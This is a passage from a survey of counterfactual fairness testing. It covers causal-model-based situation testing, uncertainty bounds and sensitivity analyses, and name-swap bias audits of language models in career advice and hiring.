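This method needs only past decisions, so an auditor who cannot run the program can still use it. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) change the second step. They calculate the complainant's counterfactual by abduction, action and prediction, then look for the k people outside the group closest to that counterfactual.

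The calculation requires a causal model with a full set of structural equations. Alvarez and Ruggieri propose that the people involved agree on this model. In the first version of *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023), they describe a subject expert proposing the causal graph and a modelling expert turning it into equations. In the later version, they say that the result is an agreed view of the problem and not necessarily the correct one.

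They tried the method on 5,000 invented loan applicants, using equations that gave women lower salaries and bank balances. The bank approved anyone whose salary plus five times their balance exceeded $225,000. Adjusting the comparator does not always help the complainant. One woman earned $35,000 and had about $7,000 in the bank. Her male counterpart would have had $50,796 and $13,852, but the bank would have refused him too, since $50,796 + 5 × $13,852 is only about $120,000.

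With k = 15, ordinary situation testing flagged 55 of the 1,712 women, and the counterfactual version flagged those 55 and 233 more. In the 233 additional cases, the bank had refused 92% of the women in the control groups and 99% of the men with similar finances, so ordinary situation testing did not flag them. But the bank had refused only 5% of the men who resembled the women's counterparts.

The larger number does not show that the counterfactual version is more accurate, because Alvarez and Ruggieri wrote the disadvantage into the same equations that produced the counterparts. The choice of comparator matters more when the causal model gives the attribute a larger effect. On the law school data, with an invented admissions rule, the counterfactual version flagged 256 non-white applicants and the ordinary version flagged 33. For women, the figures were 78 and 77, probably because sex has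 little effect on the scores in this model, as Kusner and colleagues had found.

A complainant may also belong to two protected groups. When Alvarez and Ruggieri tested non-white women for race and sex discrimination separately and required a positive result on both, they flagged 8 women. When they treated non-white women as a single group, they flagged 130. According to Alvarez and Ruggieri, European Union law recognises the first kind of claim, multiple discrimination, but not the second, intersectional discrimination.

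#### What the neighbours add

Since counterfactual fairness already compares a complainant with a counterpart, one might ask why the neighbours are necessary. Alvarez and Ruggieri answer that courts want evidence of a pattern, and that a single comparison might be a fluke. With p_c and p_t as the refusal rates in the control and test groups, they treat a difference as statistically significant if

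p_c − p_t − 1.64 √([p_c(1 − p_c) + p_t(1 − p_t)] / k) > 0

If the lender refused 12 of 15 people in the control group and 6 of 15 in the test group, the difference would be 0.40 and the left side about 0.13, so the result would count as significant.

This margin covers only chance variation among the neighbours, not errors in the equations, which would put the whole test group in the wrong place. If the lender refused everyone in the control group and no one in the test group, the margin would be zero even if the equations were badly wrong.

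Comparing groups of neighbours can also flag people who received a favourable decision. When Alvarez and Ruggieri included each woman and her counterpart in their groups of neighbours, they flagged 420 women in the loan example. A direct comparison of each woman with her counterpart flagged only 376 of them. Alvarez and Ruggieri present the other 44 as possible discrimination that counterfactual fairness misses. But the bank would have approved the counterpart in all 44 cases, and the direct comparison would have flagged any woman the bank had rejected, so it must have approved all 44 women. They were close to the threshold and had neighbours who fell below it, which may be evidence about the neighbours.

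Raising k, the number of neighbours, from 15 to 250 also increased the number of women flagged from 288 to 534 when the groups contained only neighbours. As k grows, the groups include people less and less like the complainant or the counterpart, until the method compares the refusal rates of all women and all men.

Alvarez and Ruggieri say that their method puts into practice an idea from Kohler-Hausmann, which they call "fairness given the difference". The method avoids the mistake of changing a person's sex and leaving everything else the same. But it still represents salary as an effect of sex, so it does not answer the objection that race and sex partly consist of the things a causal model lists as their effects.

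### A causal graph that guides the search

*Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) uses a causal graph for a more limited purpose. Its tool, CausalFT, works with existing search tools such as ADF and ExpGA, which look for inputs that fail the attribute swap. CausalFT runs LiNGAM on the program's training data to estimate a causal graph. It then picks the feature on which A has the strongest estimated direct effect. For race in the law school data, for example, it picked the entrance exam score.

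During the search, the two records in a pair may differ in A, in the chosen feature, or in both. The search tool changes only the other features.

A pair of records that differs in two features cannot show discrimination without further information. Program P refuses a record with A = 0 and a score of 55 and approves one with A = 1 and a score of 72, but it would make the same decisions if both records had A = 0. To call the result an effect of A, the tester would need a reason to think that the first applicant would have scored 72 with A = 1. CausalFT does not provide one, because it does not calculate what value the other feature would have had.

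Du and Chen recognise this and count only pairs that differ in A alone. In one example from census data, their tool, CausalFT, found that a program made different predictions for a separated man and a married woman who were otherwise identical. Either sex or marital status could explain the difference, so CausalFT searched the test data and found a married man who matched the woman in everything except sex. The program's predictions for those two also differed, so the tool reported that pair. Du and Chen say about 24% of pairs need this kind of repair, though their counts imply between 13% and 23%. The repair succeeded for about 81% of those pairs.

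The final test is therefore still an attribute swap. The causal graph affects only where the tool searches, so errors in it are much less serious than errors in Alvarez and Ruggieri's equations. A bad graph may waste time, but any failure the tool reports is a real failure of the swap test. The graph that LiNGAM produced for the census data does contain an error, since it shows age affecting sex through marital status.

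Du and Chen ran 1,296 comparisons, covering eight datasets, four types of program, six search tools and three measures. Adding CausalFT significantly improved the results in 1,209 of them, or 93%. In one of the larger improvements, a tool that generated 10,000 inputs found 3,440 failures with CausalFT and 3,020 without it. But only a third of the comparisons counted failures of the swap. The rest measured gaps between groups among the generated inputs, and a larger gap counted as a better result. As with Themis, gaps among artificial inputs may be weak evidence of gaps among real applicants.

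CausalFT also did better than a method that picks the second feature by correlation in 64% of comparisons (831). This percentage understates its advantage, because both methods picked the same feature for six of the 18 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, so they always tied there. When they picked different features, CausalFT did better in 831 of 864 comparisons. The estimated graph therefore seems useful for finding failures, even though some of its arrows cannot represent real causes.

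CausalFT makes the inputs somewhat more realistic by keeping every value within the range found in the data and requiring one record in each reported pair to come from the original test data. The other record may still be impossible. For example, if the real record describes a husband, these rules allow the other to describe a woman who is also listed as a "husband".

### Counterparts written by a language model

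A language model is trained on a great deal of text about how people's circumstances are related, so it might be able to fill in the rest of the record. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran try this in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*. They gave a small, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 a person's record and asked what the record would contain if the person's race were different. They told the model to change only features that race could plausibly affect and to avoid stereotypes. They supplied no causal rules, so the model's general knowledge replaced the structural equations.

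They used two datasets, one for predicting urinary tract infections in young children and the other for predicting reoffending in Broward County. They ran LiNGAM on each dataset and rejected any draft counterpart that broke a dependency it found. They rejected 32% of the 398 drafts for the medical data and 23% of the 3,696 drafts for the criminal justice data.

The language model often disagreed with the patterns in the data, but it is hard to say which was wrong. Anderson and colleagues note that LiNGAM may be unreliable if there are hidden confounders, so a good counterfactual might fail because the graph is mistaken.

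The instructions are also hard to follow. Suppose the language model has to write a white counterpart for a Black defendant with four prior convictions. If heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods led to some of those convictions, the counterpart should have fewer. But lowering the number for a white defendant could equally reflect a stereotype. If the language model leaves the number at four to avoid that risk, the result is a plain attribute swap.

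Anderson and colleagues also made plain swaps, and used both kinds of pair to adjust a program's internal activations so that race would affect its predictions less. The swaps mostly reduced the measured effect of race more, but they also lowered accuracy more. The team suspects this is because some swapped records are unrealistic. Other differences may have contributed, since the two sets of pairs differed in size and only the written counterparts went through the check. The comparison also does not show whether the written counterparts were closer to what the people's records would have been.

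### Programs P and Q under each method

The table assumes that situation testing uses only close neighbours and that Alvarez and Ruggieri's version uses the original equation, X = 50 + 10A + U.

| Method | Program P | Program Q | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlipTest | Fails | Passes | People of equal rank in the two groups get the same decision |
| Ordinary situation testing | Passes | Fails | People with similar scores get similar decisions |
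| Counterfactual situation testing | Fails | Passes | People like the complainant and people like the counterpart get similar decisions |
| CausalFT | Passes | Fails | The search found no input that fails the attribute swap |
| Counterpart written by a language model | Depends on the score it writes | Depends on the score it writes | The decision is the same for this particular counterpart |

Ordinary situation testing supports a complaint against Program Q from an applicant with A = 1 and a score of 55. Q refuses this applicant and similar applicants with A = 1, but approves applicants with A = 0 and about the same score. The counterfactual version compares the same applicant with people who have A = 0 and a score of about 45. Q refuses them too, so the complaint fails.

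If a language model writes the counterpart, any verdict is possible. Suppose it writes one for the applicant with A = 0 and a score of 55, whom P refuses and Q approves.

| Score in the counterpart, with A = 1 | Program P | Program Q |
|---|---|---|
| 55 to 59 | Passes | Fails |
| 60 to 62 | Fails | Fails |
| 63 or more | Fails | Passes |

With a score of 61, both programs would fail the test for this applicant, whereas the attribute swap and the original equation each fail at most one. By comparing many counterparts with the records, the tester might notice that the counterparts' scores were too low on average. But even if the average were right, the tester could not tell from the records which score belonged to which applicant.

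More realistic inputs would not identify the right counterpart either. Scores of 55, 61 and 65 are all common among applicants with A = 1, so each counterpart could be a real person, but that does not make any of them the same applicant with a different A.

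## Testing when the causal model is uncertain

Instead of choosing one counterpart for each applicant, a tester can repeat the test under several assumptions and report how much the verdict changes.

### Fairness under several models at once

*When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) describes how to train programs to be roughly fair under several competing causal models. Experts may disagree about which arrows belong in the graph, how much of a feature is random noise, or which routes from A to the decision are acceptable. For example, they may agree that race affects how much students study by affecting whether they need a job, but disagree about whether it affects study in any other way.

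Requiring exact fairness under every model is usually too strict. Suppose experts agree that the lender's two groups differ by ten points on average, but disagree about how much of that difference is caused by A and how much by birthplace. If A causes all ten points, the program must treat a record with A = 0 and a score of 55 like one with A = 1 and a score of 65. If A causes only four, it must treat the first record like one with A = 1 and a score of 59. A program that is fair under both models must therefore treat scores of 59 and 65 alike when A = 1, along with any other two scores six points apart. If a third expert thinks that A causes five points, scores one point apart must also be treated alike. Every whole-number score must then get the same decision, so the lender has to approve everybody or nobody.

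Russell and colleagues therefore allow small differences. If f is the program's numerical prediction and x_{A←a′} stands for the features a person would have had with A = a′, they require

|f(x_{A←a}, a) − f(x_{A←a′}, a′)| ≤ ε

for every person and every model on the list. Some models give a person a whole distribution of possible counterparts. For these, the requirement is

P(|f(x_{A←a}, a) − f(x_{A←a′}, a′)| ≤ ε | X = x, A = a) ≥ 1 − δ

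With δ = 0.2, for example, the prediction may change by more than ε for at most 20% of a person's possible counterparts.

Changing A does not affect Program Q's adjusted score, X − 10A, if A adds ten points to X, but it changes the score by six points if A adds only four. Subtracting seven points instead of ten would limit the change to three points under either model. But three points can turn a refusal into an approval for someone near the threshold, so a small ε does not guarantee the same decision.

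Russell and colleagues train such a program by adding a penalty for each causal model, which grows with the amount by which the change in predictions exceeds ε. They increase the weight on these penalties until the requirement holds for 95% of people under both models. On the law school data, the two models were those behind Fair K and Fair Add, and race was the only protected attribute. Predictions were less accurate when ε was smaller.

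They considered averaging over the models instead, but an average prediction can be very unfair under one or even all of the models, and a regulator may want to know the worst case. A tester can apply the same requirement to an existing program by generating counterparts from each model and reporting the largest change. The result covers only the listed models. In the lending example, all three experts assume that applicants would keep the same U, so they may all be wrong in the same way.

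### Bounds on unfairness

Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, do not need a list of models. From a causal graph and data, they calculate a range that contains the true amount of unfairness in any model that fits both. For people with A = 0 and features z, that amount is

D = P(approved if A had been 1 | A = 0, z) − P(approved | A = 0, z)

The data give the second probability but do not determine the first if z includes a mediator. The first probability must still lie between the lowest and highest approval rates among people with A = 1 whose other relevant features are the same. These two rates give the bounds on D.

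The tester also chooses a tolerance, τ. The program is fair to these people if the whole range lies between −τ and τ, and unfair if it lies entirely above τ or entirely below −τ. Otherwise, the data are inconclusive.

Suppose a lender records only whether a score is low or high, and its program leaves part of each decision to chance. It approves applicants at these rates:

| | Low score | High score |
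|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 20% | 80% |
| A = 1 | 50% | 80% |

An applicant with A = 0 and a low score has a 20% chance of approval. With A = 1, the chance would be 50% if the score stayed low and 80% if it became high. D is therefore between 30 and 60 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points, the program is unfair to this applicant whatever the score would have been with A = 1.

Now suppose the program ignores A and approves 20% of applicants with low scores and 80% of those with high scores in both groups. For the same applicant, D is between 0 and 60 points, so these bounds are inconclusive.

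The distribution of scores can narrow the range. Suppose that nothing confounds A and the score, and that 40% of applicants with A = 0 have high scores, compared with 70% of those with A = 1. Then 70% of the A = 0 group would have had high scores with A = 1. Only 40% of the group actually have high scores, so at least 30% of the group would have gone from low to high. That is half of the 60% who have low scores, so the average chance of approval for low scorers would have been at least 50%. D is between 30 and 60 points again, and the program is unfair.

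If 40% of each group had high scores, the same reasoning would put D between 0 and 40 points. The case would stay undecided, because A might affect nobody's score or might raise many scores and lower just as many.

*PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) turns this more thorough reasoning into an optimisation problem. In the example, the method sorts people into four types by whether their score would be low or high under each value of A, much as Fawkes and Evans sorted them by decision. It then searches the mixtures of types that reproduce the data for those with the largest and smallest unfairness. The method also covers path-specific fairness. The algorithm in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* can bound any measure of counterfactual fairness from categorical data, without assuming linear equations.

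The simpler bounds are often useless for a program that gives a definite yes or no. Programs P and Q each approve some applicants with A = 1 and refuse others, depending on the score. For the applicant with A = 0 and a score of 55, the bounds therefore allow the chance of approval if A were 1 to be anything from 0% to 100%. The simpler bounds can show that a program is fair only if the mediators make little difference to its decisions.

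### How much hidden confounding would matter

Wu, Zhang and Wu assume that the graph has no hidden common causes. In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) measure how much unfairness such a cause could produce. In their law school model, race affects undergraduate grades and entrance exam scores, and grades also affect exam scores. Grades and exam scores each have an error term for everything else that affects them. A hidden cause, such as family income, might raise or lower both error terms together. The correlation between the error terms, p, measures the strength of this confounding.

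The data do not determine p, so the analyst chooses a value and works out the consequences:

1. Fit the equations with p = 0 and train a predictor on the error terms. If p really is 0, this predictor is counterfactually fair.
2. Fit the equations again with the chosen p.
3. Use the new equations to calculate what each student's grades and exam score would have been with a different race.
4. Run the predictor on these results, still using the original equations to calculate the error terms.
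5. Average the squared changes in the predictions.

With more than two features, the analyst sets a maximum correlation and a computer searches for the worst combination of correlations within that limit. The correlations cannot always all be set to the maximum. For example, if one feature is equally correlated with two others that are uncorrelated with each other, neither correlation can exceed about 0.71.

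On the law school data, unfairness jumped as p moved away from 0, rose slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose faster. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slightly wrong model caused the jump and numerical instability caused the final rise. If they are right, only the slow rise is evidence about confounding. Negative correlations produced less unfairness. The researchers found a similar pattern in a 2014 survey of National Health Service staff in the United Kingdom, where they predicted health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation.

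In both experiments, the fair predictor's worst result was better than the results for two ordinary predictors, one of which used race. But this comparison does not show which predictor depends less on race, because the results measure different things. The fair predictor's results measure how much its predictions would change with race, while the ordinary predictors' results measure how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's predictions for the same people.

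This kind of confounding would do no harm in a purely linear model, as long as nothing confounds race. The analyst might misjudge how much of race's effect on exam scores passes through grades, but would still get the total effect right, so the calculated error terms would not change with race. The method is more informative for curved relationships, which the team's polynomial equations allow.

An analyst can also work backwards, by finding the smallest p that would make the unfairness unacceptable and asking experts whether confounding that strong is plausible. But the experiments leave out any hidden cause of both race and the scores, such as birthplace, and rely on the assumption that students would keep the same error terms if their race were different. The analysis also would not show that the verdict on Program Q depends on ρ, because the invented lender has only one feature and so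 has no second error term to correlate with the first.

### What a partly known graph can settle

An algorithm that estimates a causal graph from records often leaves the direction of some arrows open. Suppose the records contain A, the credit score X and the interest rate R on an existing loan, and that A and R are associated overall but independent among people with the same score. Three graphs fit:

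A → X → R  
A ← X → R  
A ← X ← R

The score and the interest rate are descendants of A in the first graph but not in the other two. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, call such features possible descendants. A feature is a definite descendant if it is a descendant in every graph that fits, and a definite non-descendant if it is a descendant in none.

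If A is race, a credit score does not cause it, so only the first graph is left. Zuo and colleagues prove more generally that if nothing in the graph causes A, every other feature is either a definite descendant or a definite non-descendant of A, even if the direction of some other arrows is unknown. By the lemma on non-descendants, a program that uses only definite non-descendants is counterfactually fair in every remaining graph, so the tester does not need any structural equations.

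They tried this on the mathematics grades of 395 students, with sex as the protected attribute. Assuming nothing in the data causes sex, they found four descendants of it: study time, going out with friends, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends. A predictor that left out sex and these four features had an error of 3.51, compared with 3.48 for one that left out only sex. The measured unfairness fell from 0.25 to zero, but the lemma guarantees this if the graph is right.

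Without the assumption about A, designers have to decide whether a predictor should use variables that may be descendants of A. On 100 random graphs with ten variables each, a predictor that left out only A had an average unfairness of 0.200. Leaving out the definite descendants as well reduced this to 0.023. Leaving out the possible descendants too reduced it to zero but raised the error from 1.03 to 1.14.

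These results settle cases in which a program uses no descendant of A. Programs P and Q both use the score, which is a descendant, so a tester still needs equations to judge them. Zuo and colleagues also assume no hidden confounders and a representative sample.

### Sampling many graphs

*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* uses many possible graphs to audit programs that may use descendants of A. The tester first draws random samples from the training data with replacement, so each sample repeats some records and omits others. For each sample, an algorithm finds the graphs that fit the data and contain none of the arrows the tester has ruled out. The tester then fits linear equations to every graph, calculates counterparts and runs the program on them.

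For each graph, the tester then calculates the two shares given earlier for Programs P and Q. The positive switch rate is the share of negative predictions that would become positive with a different A, and the negative switch rate is the share of positive predictions that would become negative. The more either rate varies across the graphs, the more the verdict depends on the choice of graph.

One experiment used 1,000 artificial records with a protected attribute A and two features, X₁ and X₂. The program was a logistic regression that used only the two features. The table gives the program's positive switch rate when A changed from 0 to 1.

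| What the tester assumed | Average rate | 95% of graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.5% | 0% to 60.0% |
| Neither feature causes A | 57.9% | 50.0% to 66.7% |
| A does not directly affect X₁ | 0.4% | 0% to 6.7% |
| A does not directly affect X₂ | 18.4% | 0% to 59.2% |

The results for the same program thus range from almost no dependence on A to an effect on more than half of the negative predictions. The 20.5% average obtained with no assumptions is probably misleading, because it seems to combine graphs in which A has little or no effect with others in which A affects about 60% of negative predictions.

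A narrow range shows only that the graphs allowed by an assumption give similar results, not that the assumption is right. Ruling out the arrow from A to X₁ and ruling out arrows into A each gave a fairly narrow range, but the verdicts were opposite.

The same study tested programs that predicted reoffending in Broward County without using race. It assumed that no other feature in the data causes race, age or sex, and that these three do not cause one another. These assumptions left 352 possible causal graphs. Under logistic regression, about 39% of the Black defendants predicted to reoffend (range 37% to 42%) would have had the opposite prediction if they had been white. About 27% of the white defendants predicted not to reoffend (range 25% to 29%) would have had the opposite prediction if they had been Black.

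So the verdict hardly depended on which of these graphs was right. But all the models had linear equations and no hidden variables, so the ranges leave out uncertainty about those assumptions.

### Testing whether two sets of outputs are close enough

A tester also has to decide how large a difference matters. *Testing for Causal Fairness* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model that rates photos of men at 73% and photos of women at 73.5%. With enough data, a test for any difference would classify this as unfair. The paper's method, CF-CLOT, instead tests whether the program's outputs before and after a change to A are within a chosen distance ε of each other.

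The distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1. The program fails if the measured distance is greater than

ε + zσ/√m

where m is the number of outputs in each set, σ measures how much the estimate varies, and z is about 1.64 if the tester accepts a 5% risk of failing a program whose true distance is ε. With few outputs, the margin is large and even an unfair program may pass.

Fu and colleagues suggest a tolerance of 0 for race, up to 0.1 for gender and more than 0.1 for age. In their experiments, some attributes passed with a tolerance of 0.3 but failed with 0.1. The distance is not in percentage points, so it is hard to tell what a given tolerance allows. For decisions that are either yes or no, one simple version of their formula is

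distance = 2(p − q)² ÷ [4 − p² − (1 − p)² − q² − (1 − q)²]

where p and q are the approval rates before and after the change. Suppose half the invented lender's applicants have A = 1, and the tester swaps A for all of them. Program Q's approval rate rises from 27% to 46%, but the distance is only about 0.02. With a tolerance of 0.1, Q would pass despite a difference of 19 percentage points.

Fu and colleagues call their criterion counterfactual, but they change only the attribute under test and keep the other features fixed. Their test is therefore closer to the attribute swap, and Program P passes it at any tolerance. The test can also miss failures that the swap finds, because it compares whole distributions. If the company that prefers younger men and older women has equal numbers of men and women in each age group, swapping everyone's sex leaves its overall hiring rate the same, and the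 company passes.

### Testing whether a fairness practice still works

Developers often rely on standard practices to make programs fairer, such as removing the protected attribute or adjusting the decisions afterwards. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a practice that works on one dataset would still work if the causes behind the data were slightly different.

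Their tool estimates a partly directed graph from a dataset and lists every way of completing it. It fits equations to each completed graph and uses them to generate artificial datasets, rejecting records too unlike the real ones. It then trains programs on these datasets with and without the practice, and searches for two graphs that give contradictory results. It measures unfairness as the gap between groups in how often people who merit a favourable decision get one. This is a group measure, so the causal graphs are used only to produce plausible variations of the data.

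The tool tested two methods of adjusting decisions, using five datasets and three types of program. One method passed in 5 of the 15 combinations and the other in 2. With logistic regression on census data, for example, the first method widened the gap by 0.27 in one artificial dataset and narrowed it by 0.10 in another.

Some of these contradictions may come from graphs that a tester would reject. One of the completed graphs for the census data has an arrow from occupation to gender. Monjezi and colleagues defend the arrow as representing how occupations shape society's view of gender, but the data record each person's gender, which their occupation did not cause. The tool would exclude this graph if it used Zuo and colleagues' assumption that nothing in the graph causes A. The tool's results therefore show that the practices can fail, but it might find fewer failures with a more careful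 choice of graphs.

### What a tester may lack

| Method | What it varies | What a tester may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness under several models | The causal model, within a list | Complete models with equations, and a way to run the program on the counterparts |
| Bounds | How people's mediators respond to A | A causal graph, and decisions with each person's A and mediators |
| Sensitivity to hidden confounding | Correlations between error terms | A graph, the general form of the equations, and data that include A |
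| Partly known graph | The direction of some arrows | A list of the features the program uses, and representative data that include A |
| Sampled graphs | The arrows | Data that include A, and a way to run the program on the counterparts |
| CF-CLOT | The tolerance | A field for A, and a way to run the program |
| Tests of fairness practices | The arrows and their strengths | The training data, and the ability to retrain the program |

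Bounds are the most practical of these methods for an auditor who has only past decisions, as in New York, because the auditor can calculate them from approval rates by group and score without running the program again. Missing data on applicants' race or sex, which were common in New York's audits, would widen the range of possible unfairness.

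## Identity swaps in tests of language models

A prompt to a language model may state a person's identity or hint at it with a name or pronoun, and it may have no separate field for race or sex. To apply the attribute swap, a tester changes the words that indicate identity, keeps the rest of the prompt the same, and compares the model's answers.

Researchers first swapped identities in short template sentences. In 2018, for example, Rudinger and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues used sentences with "he" or "she" to test whether software linked pronouns to stereotypical occupations. Garg and colleagues (2019) introduced counterfactual token fairness, where a token is a word or part of a word. According to *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026), Garg's team swapped a word that names a group in an online comment and penalised any change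 in a classifier's toxicity rating. For instance, a comment about Muslims should get the same rating when "Muslims" is replaced with "Christians".

A toxicity rating is one number, so a change in it is easy to measure. Chatbot answers are harder to compare because two answers can give the same advice in different words.

### An audit of career advice

For *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues wrote 30 requests for career advice. Before each request they put a sentence such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional", using all eight combinations of younger or older, male or female, and US-born or immigrant. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B each received all 240 prompts and refused none.

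The team then counted hedging words, such as "might" and "perhaps", and measured how positive each answer sounded. GPT-4 hedged more with younger US-born men than with older US-born women (0.73 against 0.40, p = 0.012). Llama's answers sounded less positive for older immigrant women than for younger immigrant men (0.55 against 0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1, p = 0.047).

These results are weak evidence of bias. The hedging difference is less than one word in a 150-word answer. The team compared 28 pairs of identities on four measures for two models, which makes 224 comparisons, and did not correct for the number of comparisons. If identity made no difference, about 11 would still fall below p = 0.05 by chance. The team also collected only one answer per prompt, so they could not tell how much answers to the same prompt vary. They describe their findings as exploratory.

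### Audits of hiring

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave 14 language models pairs of job applications that were identical except that one applicant had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, answering only "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

GPT-3.5, from 2023, answered yes for White names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap that Kline, Rose and Walters found in a field experiment with large American employers. None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, although two of these results would not remain significant after a correction for testing 14 models. GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. Gao and colleagues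 suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias first overshot and later improved, but they did not test this explanation.

Llama 3.1 8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%, although the gap between groups was only three points. About 2,180 of these pairs favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White name, so most of the changes cancelled out. Some of the changes may have come from the particular names rather than from race, which a tester could check by swapping one White name for another.

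Test results also depend on the prompt. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the hiring prompts included realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Gao and colleagues used a short profile and a one-word answer, so the small gaps they found may not carry over to a real hiring system. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit of hiring, lending and triage by Vohra and Ravikiran, in which the effects of ties and of a preference for options in a certain position were about as large as the demographic effects.

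Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills but differed in names, titles such as "Mr.", pronouns, affiliations and languages. The researchers also added descriptive words that fit gender stereotypes, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In both roles, every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

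This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' results, in which most of the newer models favoured women. The tasks differed, but the descriptive words also explain part of the conflict. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues also combined male names with the words for women and female names with the words for men. The table shows how much each change raised the salary estimate when the model acted as an ordinary recruiter.

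| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-coded words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

With GPT-4o-mini, the men's advantage came entirely from the descriptive words. In the senior expert role, the name, title and pronouns had a significant effect only with Llama. An audit that changes several cues at once can therefore find a real difference without showing that the model responded to the applicant's gender.

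Changing a name can also affect steps before the final decision. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examined nearly a million résumé summaries that language models wrote for applicants with different names. Bias appeared mainly in the evaluations of applicants, not in the facts reported, and these differences made later hiring decisions less stable.

### What else the swap changes

Keita and colleagues cite evidence that names suggest a person's education, income and citizenship, as well as race and sex. Names also suggest age, because first names go in and out of fashion. With GPT-3.5, using the title "Mrs." instead of "Ms." changed the salary gap between men and women by $570. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names for each group, so no single name could determine the result. But using many names does not remove the effect of social class if most of the names in one group suggest a lower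 class.

A model may also fail to pick up the intended signal. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the applicants' groups, the models recognised the Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arab versions at least 98.5% of the time. They recognised the White versions only 8% of the time, and usually answered that they could not tell. Comparing the Black and White versions therefore partly means comparing a résumé that reveals the applicant's race with one that does not.

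Some prompts should get a different answer after a swap. Demir and colleagues built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender, and used a language model to label them. About two-thirds were requests that should get the same answer, such as for cooking instructions. The rest included requests where race or gender matters, such as for notable female filmmakers, and requests where either the same answer or a different one is reasonable.

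Automatic swaps can also change too much. Demir and colleagues' program leaves "Black Friday" unchanged and usually replaces "her" correctly with "him" or "his". But it changes every gendered word it recognises, including those about other people, so a man's advice to his son becomes a woman's advice to her daughter.

### Differences between runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can fail a swap by chance, like the coin-tossing lender. Suppose a model invites an applicant to an interview with probability p = 90% under one name and q = 80% under another. If a tester runs each version once, the two decisions will differ with probability

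p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = 0.18 + 0.08 = 26%

But two runs under the first name would differ 18% of the time, and two runs under the second 32% of the time, for an average of 25%. The swap adds only one percentage point to this average. In general, it adds (p − q)², where p and q are the interview rates under the two names. Counting changed decisions therefore almost hides a ten-point difference between those rates.

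Comparing rates over many runs works better, but even with 100 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference would be five points, so a ten-point gap would be barely distinguishable from chance. Gao and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, but Keita and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee identical outputs.

Keita and colleagues also asked for job recommendations. With GPT-4o-mini, the top five jobs for the male and female versions of a résumé had an average overlap score of 0.372. Two such lists score 0.25 if they share two jobs and 0.43 if they share three. Gender may explain little of this difference, because two lists for the same version might differ almost as much. To provide a baseline, Keita and colleagues sent GPT-4o-mini each prompt twice in a small experiment with eight résumés.

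### A résumé that passes the swap

Suppose an employer tells a language model to invite anyone with at least seven years of experience. Anna Keller qualified eight years ago and took two years of maternity leave, so she has six years of experience and the model rejects her. A tester changes her name to Daniel and "she" to "he". The model still counts six years and rejects Daniel too, so it passes the test.

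Now suppose a causal model implies that this applicant would have taken no leave as a man.

| Version | Leave | Experience | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's résumé | 2 years | 6 years | Reject |
| Name and pronouns swapped | 2 years | 6 years | Reject |
| Counterfactual résumé | None | 8 years | Invite |

The language model is not counterfactually fair because, like Program P, it ignores sex but uses a feature that sex has affected. The swapped résumé is also odd, because it describes a man on maternity leave. The tester could change this to "parental leave", but the model might respond differently to a father who took two years off.

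Many papers cite Kusner and colleagues' definition but change only the identity words. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues do this too, but their prompts include almost nothing else about the person, so changing only those words is nearly the same as the test the definition requires. A résumé, by contrast, contains many features that race or sex may have affected.

In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) object that adding identities to finished résumés breaks the usual links between identity and other features. They instead generated 60,800 résumés from American population statistics, so that education and experience vary with race, sex and age roughly as they do among real workers. They could then separate effects that pass through qualifications from effects that pass through names and addresses. In tests of eight models, they found patterns of discrimination that overall gaps between groups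 did not reveal.

Yu and colleagues assume that first names depend only on gender and age, so distinctively Black first names are no more common among their Black applicants than among white applicants of the same gender and age. The applicants' addresses give only the state, so the test cannot show how a model responds to a particular neighbourhood. The results are averages, so they would not show what would have been on Anna Keller's résumé if she had been a man.

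### Training a model to give consistent answers

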